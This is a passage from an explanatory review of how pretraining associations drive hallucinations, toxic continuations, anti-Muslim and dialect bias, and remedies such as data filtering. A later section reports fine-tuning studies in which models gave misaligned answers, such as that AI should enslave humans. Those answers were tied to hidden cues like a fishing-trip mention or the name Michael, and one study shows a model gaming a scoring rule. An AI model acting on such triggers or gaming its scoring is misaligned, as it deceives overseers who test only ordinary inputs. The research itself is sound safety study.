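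Pretraining is expensive, so researchers would probably have to use small models. A cheaper option is to give one open base model several kinds of post-training and run FormatSpread after each. If the best and worst formats stayed the same, the differences between formats would more likely come from the pretrained model than from post-training, although the cause could be its tokeniser or architecture rather than the text it was trained on.

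## Tracing single wrong answers to the words that trigger them

Any combination of words in a prompt, adjacent or not, could trigger a trained model's wrong answer. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, developed a way to find the trigger by randomly changing the prompt and seeing which parts reproduce the error.

### Scattered words as triggers

The basic unit of this analysis is the subsequence, which is what remains of a text after deleting any number of tokens and keeping the rest in order. "Singer ... New York" is a subsequence of "The successful singer was born in New York", but "New York ... singer" is not, because it changes the order. A prompt of 20 different tokens has more than a million subsequences.

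In the main example, the model has to continue a passage about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". One correct continuation is "vis Crespo", for Elvis Crespo. OLMo-7B instead tended towards "ton John", although Elton John was not born in New York. Adding a sentence saying that the singer never watched the Lion King made "ton John" even more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, but never having watched it is little evidence that the singer is him. GPT-4o also failed to name Crespo in a similar test.

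Sun and colleagues measure how strongly a subsequence promotes an answer:

association = log [ P(answer in output | subsequence in prompt) / P(answer in output) ]

This association is the pointwise mutual information between parts of a prompt and parts of the model's output, rather than between words in a training text. If "ton John" appears in 1% of all outputs and in 4% of outputs for prompts containing "Lion ... King", the association is log 4, or about 1.4.

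They then add up the associations of all the subsequences in the prompt:

log P(answer | prompt) = log P(answer) + sum of associations

If two answers are equally common overall, the one with the larger sum is more likely. With invented numbers, the singer example might work like this:

| Part of the prompt | Association with "ton John" | Association with "vis Crespo" |
|---|---|---|
| "successful singer ... El" | 4.6 | 2.3 |
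| "born in New York" | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| "Lion King", if added | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| New sum | 5.7 | 3.9 |

The model answers Elton John even though the birthplace is more strongly associated with Crespo. When the wrong answer has a much larger sum, the model makes a confident error. If no part of the prompt is strongly associated with either answer, as with a rare fact, the choice is close to random. The formula therefore covers both misleading associations and missing knowledge, the two rival accounts of hallucination.

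### Why the sum is only a rough guide

The formula requires the subsequences to be independent of each other, both in general and among the cases where the answer appears. They can't be, because they overlap. Any prompt that contains "Lion King" also contains "Lion" and "King".

Adding their associations therefore counts the same evidence several times. Suppose "ton John" has a base rate of 1%, "Lion" or "King" alone raises it to 4%, and the two together raise it to 8%. The formula multiplies 1% by 4, 4 and 8, which gives a probability of 128%.

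Sun and colleagues present the sum as an intuitive picture, not a rigorous proof, and in practice they compare only the strongest trigger for each answer. They also prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can give each subsequence a nearly separate internal code, and they suggest this makes the associations act independently. But "Lion" still appears wherever "Lion King" does, even if a network can respond to each separately, and the proof doesn't show that trained models use such codes.

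The assumption that both answers are equally common is also doubtful. If "ton John" were ten times as common as "vis Crespo" overall, Crespo's associations would have to be larger by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to make up the difference. A model could then name Elton John partly because his name is common, regardless of the prompt.

### The tracing algorithm

The search for a trigger needs neither assumption, because it measures the association of each candidate directly:

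1. Make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that have similar internal codes. "Born" might become "died", for instance, and "years" might become "weeks".
2. Run the model on the variants and record which outputs contain the wrong answer.
3. Score each token in the original prompt by how much more often the wrong answer appears when that token is present.
4. Keep the 20 best tokens, extend each with one more token from the prompt, score the pairs and keep the best 20 again.
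5. Continue with longer subsequences, and report the best one of each length.

If "ton John" appears in 10% of all variants but in 40% of those that keep both "singer" and "El", that pair scores log 4.

The researchers change the prompt themselves, so this is an intervention, and it tests the output link. To check each trigger, they put it into new contexts, made up of either random tokens or text written by other language models, and measured how often the wrong answer reappeared.

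The tests used seven kinds of task, including writing biographies, citing scientific papers and factorising numbers. The table gives the average percentage of outputs in which the wrong answer reappeared when each method could keep half of the prompt's tokens.

| Method of choosing tokens | Llama-70B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (how much the model draws on each token) | 19.8 | 24.0 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted to altered prompts) | 15.9 | 19.1 |
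| Gradient SHAP (sensitivity to small changes) | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| ReAgent (effect of replacing tokens) | too slow to finish | 23.7 |
| Sun and colleagues' algorithm | 46.5 | 42.5 |

One of their examples shows that a small part of a prompt may be enough to trigger a wrong answer. When asked to summarise a paper from its web link, GPT-4o instead described the much more famous paper that introduced the Adam method for training neural networks. The algorithm traced this error to fragments of the link. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when those fragments appeared among random characters or after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

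Some of the algorithm's lead over the standard methods comes from the choice of test. The algorithm searches for tokens that reproduce an answer across contexts, which is almost exactly what the test measures, while the standard methods are designed to explain an output in one context.

The test also counts any appearance of the target words, even where they are correct. Llama-70B wrongly listed Neptune among the planets whose names contain the letter "l", and the algorithm identified "planets ... contains ... letter" as the trigger. In one of the new contexts, the model listed planets with a "t" in their names, and its correct mention of Neptune would count as reproducing the error. On these counting tasks, even the weakest standard method scored 54% with Llama-70B. The scores therefore show that the trigger and the answer are associated, but not always that the model repeats its mistake.

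They don't show how many hallucinations have such triggers either. For each task, Sun and colleagues chose the 100 prompts whose wrong answers recurred most often, which would tend to exclude random guesses about rare facts.

### Checking the triggers against the training text

To test the link to pretraining text, Sun and colleagues searched Dolma, the public pretraining corpus of OLMo-7B. Among the documents containing each trigger, they calculated the share that also contained the wrong answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger led the model to reproduce that answer.

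That is unusually direct evidence for errors that nobody planted, because it compares the model's behaviour with counts from its own training text. But the comparison is correlational and doesn't adjust for how common the answer is. "Neptune" would appear in many documents and outputs about planets, whichever trigger the algorithm had chosen. Repeating the calculation with random fragments of the same prompts would show how much the triggers contribute.

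The documents are also up to 4,096 tokens long, so a trigger and an answer could appear in the same one without having much to do with each other.

### When Elon Musk displaces Elon Ganor

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) looked for the point inside a model where the wrong association takes over. A language model processes text in layers, each revising the internal representation it receives from the previous one. The method combines Sun and colleagues' tracing with several ways of reading and altering these representations. For each layer, it maps concepts and the strength of the links between them.

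In one of their cases, the right answer was Elon Ganor, but the model named Elon Musk. The map showed a strong link from "Elon" and "tech" to "Musk", which overpowered the weaker one that depended on the full name. They summarise each map with a score:

score = strength of correct links / strength of all active links

If the links to Ganor had a strength of 0.2 and those to Musk 0.6, the score would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

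Bhatia and colleagues divide the failure into three stages. The score starts to fall at the onset layer, the wrong links become stronger than the right ones at the inversion point, and the right ones have collapsed by the commitment layer. In an example from Qwen 3, an ambiguous word appeared in a context about a river, but a competing association with money emerged at layer 15, and the model was committed to it by layer 28.

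Bhatia and colleagues describe the error as irreversible from the commitment layer onwards. The maps show that the wrong association took the lead and kept it, which is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to reverse the error. Strengthening the link to Ganor after that layer and checking whether the answer changed would test the claim. They propose such interventions as a next step and acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the two competing pathways.

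The paper's main statistical result is a correlation of −0.863 between the average score and the hallucination rate. Much of this correlation may come from how the score is defined. The score is computed at the final layer, just before the model produces its answer, and uses knowledge of which links are correct. A model whose strongest links at that layer point to the wrong answer will usually give that answer.

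The study also did not count how often "Elon" and "tech" appear with "Musk" in the training text. The pairing is undoubtedly common on the web, but the link to the training text remains an assumption.

### How models represent common tokens

Musk and Elton John also have the advantage of being famous. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found part of the machinery that adjusts for how common a token is. They studied neurons, the small units that make up much of each layer, in Pythia-410M. This model was trained on the Pile, so they could use the real token frequencies.

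Before calculating probabilities, a model gives every candidate next token a score. Stolfo and colleagues defined a frequency direction, which is each token's log frequency minus the average log frequency. For three tokens with frequencies of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the values are +2.3, 0 and −2.3. If a neuron adds half of each value to that token's score, the odds of the most common token over the rarest become ten times higher, and subtracting the same amounts makes them ten times lower.

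To find such neurons, they held each one at its average activity and measured how the model's predictions changed. They then repeated the test while preventing any change along the frequency direction. For some neurons, much of the effect disappeared, so those neurons must work largely by making tokens more or less likely according to how common they are.

When one of these neurons becomes more active, it pushes the model's output closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues were surprised to find that it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. They infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

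The neuron experiments are interventions, but they measured confidence and prediction error on ordinary text, not false answers to questions. The model's output was also closer to the overall token frequencies when it was less certain, though this result is correlational. In Sun and colleagues' formula, a preference for frequent tokens is part of an answer's base rate rather than the effect of a trigger, but it could still help a spurious association produce a wrong answer.

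Switching off a few neurons may not be enough to remove the preference for common tokens. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) identified neurons that have an exceptionally strong influence on rare tokens and that became a coordinated group during training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) concludes that the network processes rare tokens throughout its structure rather than in a separate module.

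An entity's fame, like individual tokens, affects a model's answers. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' judgements of which entities are popular with how often those entities appear in OLMo's training text. The judgements matched these frequencies better than they matched popularity on Wikipedia, especially in larger models. This is correlational evidence that models learn from pretraining which entities are popular.

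*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested whether the fame of wrong options leads 22 models to make errors on multiple-choice questions. Changing how famous the wrong options were, while keeping the questions the same, changed accuracy substantially. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. The test intervenes directly on the prompt, but more famous wrong options may also be more plausible, so fame may not explain the whole effect.

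### Altering neurons that predict hallucinations

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared neuron activity during right and wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained classifiers to predict errors from as few neurons as possible. In six models, classifiers using fewer than 0.1% of the neurons classified answers to further trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

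Such predictions are correlational. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

Gao and colleagues therefore also multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, believe misleading context, abandon right answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that these neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they seem to want.

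The same neurons predicted hallucinations in the base models, which suggests that they formed during pretraining. This finding doesn't connect them to any particular pairing in the training text, because a general tendency to supply an answer could produce a false statement about anyone, even without a misleading clue.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on two small models and measured the effect on accuracy. They tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia after altering nine neurons, and MedGemma 4B on biomedical questions after altering seven.

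| Change | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons switched off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons in the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues think this confirms that the neurons have a causal effect, since switching them off made a statistically significant difference. But accuracy fell slightly, and one might expect removing a cause of hallucinations to raise it.

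The accuracy scores may hide an improvement because the judge counted refusals as wrong. Replacing a false answer with "I don't know" would not raise accuracy, and replacing a lucky guess with it would lower accuracy. Counting false statements and refusals separately would show whether the models hallucinated less.

The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and the activity of 19 of them closely tracked that of neurons they had not selected. A second type of classifier ranked at most a quarter of the same neurons among its most important. Switching off a handful may have little effect because many others carry nearly the same signal.

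## Harmful text produced from harmless prompts

A model can also continue an innocent sentence with an insult or a scene of violence. This can happen in three ways. The model may imitate toxic writing because the prompt resembles the start of toxic web text. It may apply a stereotype that it associates with a word, such as the name of a religion. Or its training may have tied a harmful behaviour to an arbitrary cue, such as a request for Python code. Imitation doesn't require a spurious association, since the model may be correctly predicting how such a web page would continue.

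### A hundred thousand sentence openings

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for later work on toxic text with *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from an open replica of GPT-2's training text, made up of web pages linked on Reddit. They cut each sentence in half and gave the first half, about 12 tokens, to GPT-3 and four other base-model set-ups. For each prompt they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens.

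They scored the results with Perspective API, a Google classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted any text scoring at least 0.5 as toxic. About 77,000 of the prompts were harmless by that standard, yet 44% to 60% of these, depending on the model, led to at least one toxic continuation. For toxic prompts the figure was 82% to 90%.

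Allowing 25 tries makes these rates look high. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) generated one continuation per prompt with the smallest GPT-2, and 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic. If every prompt had that same risk on each try, 1 − 0.958²⁵, or 66%, of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Gehman and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 was lower, at 48%, probably because toxic continuations are concentrated on certain prompts.

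Gehman and colleagues sampled equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity and used the opening of each as a prompt. Half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 22% of the prompts were, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the beginnings of toxic sentences. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing those prompts with toxic text.

Some prompts led all five set-ups to produce extremely toxic text. Among these, the harmless-looking prompts tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". The stock phrases look like token associations in the narrow sense, since a couple of common words make a particular crude ending likely.

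Gehman and colleagues also used Perspective to rate the training text, and classed 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents as toxic, compared with 2.1% of those in the replica. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's documents had been linked on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 on WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

These counts show only that GPT-2 could have learned from toxic text. A better test was to continue GPT-2's pretraining on selected documents from the replica. After training on non-toxic documents, the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. After training on toxic documents, it rose to 77%. So the toxicity of the training text affects the output, although the experiment doesn't show which word pairings the model learned.

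### Errors in the toxicity classifier

All of these figures depend on Perspective, which has spurious associations of its own. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that such classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text in African American English and of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Presumably, much as in the surname example, the classifiers learned to associate "gay" with toxicity because abusive comments often contain the word.

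Even a small classifier error rate matters when a model generates 25 continuations for each prompt. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would appear to do so for 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, of prompts. The real error rate may well be higher. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with Perspective 80% of the time, compared with 88% for 100 web documents.

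The range of 44% to 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the models produced harm. The contrast between 23% and 77% is much more reliable, because the same classifier scored both models and a constant error can't explain a gap that large. Some of the gap could still be an artefact. Documents that a biased classifier rates as non-toxic probably mention minorities less often, and a model trained on them may score well partly because it does the same.

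These measurements used Perspective API. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after December 31, 2026, so researchers will then be unable to repeat the measurements with the same tool.

### Newer base models and assistants

Later base models still produce toxic text from harmless prompts, and post-training suppresses most of it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compares base models with the assistants built from them, using prompts from DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark that reuses part of RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the paper's "toxicity probability" figures.

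| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 4.7% | 79.3% |

The paper defines this measure loosely, so the comparisons are more informative than the percentages. Each assistant started from a pretrained model that readily wrote toxic text, so an assistant's polite output is weak evidence that pretraining taught it nothing toxic.

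The paper also concludes that nouns naming minority groups can be especially strong triggers of toxic text. The objection about classifiers invalidates this conclusion, because it is based on outputs that Perspective scored at 0.8 or higher, and Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of text containing those nouns.

Assistants produce toxic text much more often when the prompt itself is bigoted. *ToxiGen* is a set of machine-written statements that imply something hateful about a minority without using slurs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four small assistants in the Llama and Qwen families gave toxic replies to 34% to 40% of prompts from this set. This measures how readily a model goes along with prejudice, not how readily it produces prejudice unprompted.

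None of these tests covers the leading assistants of late 2026, so it is not known how often those assistants write something toxic after a harmless opening. Half a sentence is also an unusual prompt for an assistant.

### Changing only the name of a group

Changing only one word in a prompt is a more informative test for stereotypes than scoring toxicity. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent. With "Christians" instead of "Muslims", 13% to 15% were violent. They also had GPT-3 complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", and the completion was "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. No single stereotyped answer was as common for any other religious group.

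Abid and colleagues counted a completion as violent if it contained a word from a list, so Perspective's biases can't affect their results. But the list is crude. It includes "shot" and "ax" and matches them even inside longer words, so a completion that mentions shots of vodka or a taxi counts as violent. These false alarms should be about as common for Christians as for Muslims, though. Even if every violent completion about Christians were a false alarm, that would explain only about 15 of the 66 points for Muslims, leaving a difference of about 50.

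The GPT-3 in this experiment was a base model, so the association can't have come from post-training. The weapons and settings varied widely, which suggests that the model wasn't reproducing a few memorised headlines. Abid and colleagues did not search the training text, so the link to that text is an inference, but a very plausible one.

Other text in the prompt could weaken the association. Starting the prompt with a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" reduced the share of violent completions, and the six most effective adjectives brought it down to 20%. "Calm" made little difference, but "luxurious" worked well, apparently because it steered the completions towards money.

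Post-training had a large effect on the results of the original test. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the test on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and found few violent completions and only a very weak bias. When they replaced the names of the religions with personal names common among their followers, violent completions increased significantly and the bias against Muslims became stronger. Names of Muslim celebrities known for something peaceful led to fewer violent completions, presumably because the model had more specific information about them.

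A proper replication on recent models is still missing. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a much larger test on six newer models, using prompts that differ only in the religion they name. But the paper labels the numbers in its main results table as illustrative placeholders, and the increases in its text don't match those in its abstract, so its results are not yet reliable evidence.

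### Changing only the dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, removed the name of the group altogether. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities of various adjectives. They also tested unpaired tweets in the two dialects, with broadly consistent results. For a set of paired tweets, the comparison is an average:

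score = average of log [ P(adjective | dialect version) / P(adjective | standard version) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.7.

The study covered 12 versions of five models. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five that Americans chose to describe Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951.

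The dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain the results. Single features, such as "finna" for something about to happen, also evoked the stereotypes. The method compares probabilities directly and uses no toxicity classifier, so the objection about classifiers does not apply to these findings.

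The link to pretraining text is weaker. Hofmann and colleagues point to web pages that mock African American English but didn't count them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. With so little genuine text, parodies could have a disproportionate influence. Counting both would be a useful next step.

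Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found the bias in newer assistants, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3. They used the same 2,019 pairs but had the models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. For each trait they calculated an effect size, the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

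d = mean difference / standard deviation of differences

A d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When the models rated the tweets separately, most effects were small to moderate. For "articulation", d was about 0.6 to 0.7 in favour of standard English in all three main models, while for "determination" it was below 0.2. When the models saw both versions side by side, the gaps generally grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect increased by 52%. Some other Llama models did not show the same increase.

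The largest effects, which were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, need some caution because a reader might reasonably call a casual tweet less sophisticated than a tidied-up translation. The models also gave lower ratings for intelligence, which are harder to defend.

### Why overt and covert measures disagree

When Hofmann and colleagues asked explicitly about African Americans, the models were far more complimentary. The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose post-training included human feedback. In this method, people judge a model's replies, and further training favours the ones they prefer. The scores range from −2 to 2 and show how favourable the models' strongest adjectives were.

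| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the group (overt) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect (covert) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt score improved greatly, while the small change in the covert score was not statistically significant. The model may have learned separate associations from different tokens, which would explain this difference. People who rate replies will mark down an insult to Black people, so training weakens the connection between "Black" and "lazy". Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Training on these datasets would therefore not weaken the connection between "finna" and "lazy". The same explanation fits Hemmatian and Varshney's results, where post-training nearly removed the bias for the word "Muslims" but not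 for Muslim names.

Post-training could also make covert bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that reward models, which score replies during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English. But post-training can't be the original source of the covert bias, because GPT-2 had it without any post-training.

Kondapally and colleagues labelled each tweet with its dialect, which increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two overt tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the dialect with the name of the group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues kept the dialect and added its name. A model could describe African Americans in general favourably and still judge a tweet more harshly when its dialect is labelled.

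### Harmful behaviour tied to an arbitrary cue

Fine-tuning can also attach harmful behaviour to a cue that, unlike religion or dialect, has no long history of prejudice behind it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave misaligned answers, for example that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

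Prompt layout, which lowered accuracy in the format tests, also made harmful answers more likely. Betley and colleagues found that models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in Python strings, which look more like the training examples. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on number sequences and found that misalignment was strongest when they put an ordinary question in the same structure as the training prompts.

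In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity before fine-tuning by comparing the base model's internal representations of the test prompts and the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to the centre of the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Pretraining may therefore help determine which prompts trigger the behaviour, even though the harmful examples appear only in fine-tuning.

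The cue can be a topic as well as a layout. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that involved fish were harmful, and the rest were normal. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

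Harmless data can even strengthen a link of this kind. The clearest demonstration in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmless behaviour, answering in German. It relies on an earlier finding that a model can pick up a trait from a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for prompts without that name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

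Pointwise mutual information shows why the ordinary lists matter. In the original 5,000 examples, every prompt contains "Michael", so the name carries no information about the source of a list and its PMI with the German-speaking copy is zero. In the mixture, only one list in 21 comes from that copy, but every list with "Michael" does, so the PMI is log 21, or about 3.0. Clarke and colleagues turn this intuition into a simple regression model, which predicts how much of the trait appears when a prompt contains the cue:

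L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p is the number of examples from the copy with the trait, n_c is the number of ordinary examples, and q is how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for the 5,000 lists alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matched lists added. If the added data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. In the experiment, replacing the ordinary lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers.

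The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. The training examples showed a model gaming a scoring rule under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Fine-tuning on these examples alone produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When four-fifths of the examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. The language model that judged the answers may also have wrongly classed some as misaligned. However, it classed only 4.5% of the same model's answers as misaligned under the ordinary prompt, and the difference between the two prompts is too large for a constant error by the judge to explain.

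Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning, not pretraining. Betley and colleagues also used fine-tuning. They produced misalignment in a base model, so the effect doesn't require earlier post-training, but the harmful examples still came from the fine-tuning data. Pretraining might create similar cues, because web text also mixes sources with recognisable layouts, and some of those sources are much nastier than others. Nobody has shown this by varying the mixture and testing the resulting models.

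## Trials of methods that reduce reliance on spurious associations

Developers can try to reduce a model's reliance on spurious associations by changing the pretraining text, training the model further, or changing how they query it. Most trials of these methods measure whether answers become more consistent, which is easier than finding out whether the model still relies on the association.

### Filtering and rewriting the pretraining text

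The most direct remedy is to remove the text from which a model learns the association. Developers commonly do this for toxicity by scoring documents with a classifier and dropping those above a cut-off. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested such filters on C4 and the Pile. Models trained on the filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering for general quality also made models worse at recognising toxicity, but it increased their toxic output.

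Later training might undo some of this loss. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports that assistants were consistently better than their base models at telling toxic statements from harmless ones, although it did not test models trained on filtered text.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes having a language model rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. It reports much lower toxicity in both the rewritten text and the models trained on it, with most of the meaning intact. But keeping the meaning could also keep the association. A politely worded article can still link Muslims with violence, as can a sober news report that passes every toxicity filter. Counting these pairings before and after rewriting would show how many remain.

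### Adding toxic text so that later training can suppress it

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to pretraining data instead of filtering it out. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text, up to 25% of the data, from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts.

Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents many features as directions in the same internal space, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a feature i by its largest overlap with any other feature:

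entanglement = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 if the feature overlaps with no other feature and 1 if it shares a direction with another. In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on more toxic text should have a less entangled toxicity direction, which developers can suppress with less damage to everything else.

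They tested this with steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text, and with DPO, a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column is the average loss on ordinary web text, where higher means a worse language model.

| Pretraining text | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
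|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

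Although toxic training text made the base model more toxic, it made the corrected models less so. Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and became more toxic again beyond that. Strong steering also raised loss from 2.60 to 3.23, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity from about 13 to 25.

The fairest comparison is between strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the model trained on toxic text, because they produced nearly the same loss. At these settings, the model trained on toxic text was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Its advantage under steering therefore depends partly on the test, though its advantage under DPO was large on both. All the toxicity scores come from Perspective and share its biases, and OLMo-1B is a very small model.

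Li and colleagues controlled the pretraining text, so their trial shows that the text affected both the base model's toxicity and how well later corrections worked. After DPO, the model that had learned more toxicity even appeared less toxic than the other.

### Training on several kinds of question

Further training takes less compute than repeating pretraining. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. These changes are larger than FormatSpread's layout changes because each version requires a different kind of answer.

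The training objective is the usual one of predicting the right answer's tokens, and only the data change. Liu and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of each version and counted a version as solved if the model got at least two right. They then calculated:

robustness = questions solved in all four versions / questions solved in at least one

The table shows results for GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. For the third row, the researchers rewrote only the 30% of training questions on which the model's accuracy varied most between versions. The model in the last row received the same amount of training as the one in the third, but only on multiple-choice questions.

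| Training | Solved in at least one | Solved in all four | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| All questions in four versions | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 30% of questions in four versions | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The last row is a good control because it shows that extra practice alone did not increase the number of questions solved in all four versions. The robustness figures look low partly because guessing inflates the denominator. A model that guessed at random would solve about half of the true-or-false versions and 16% of the multiple-choice ones (with four options), so it would solve about 58% of questions in at least one version.

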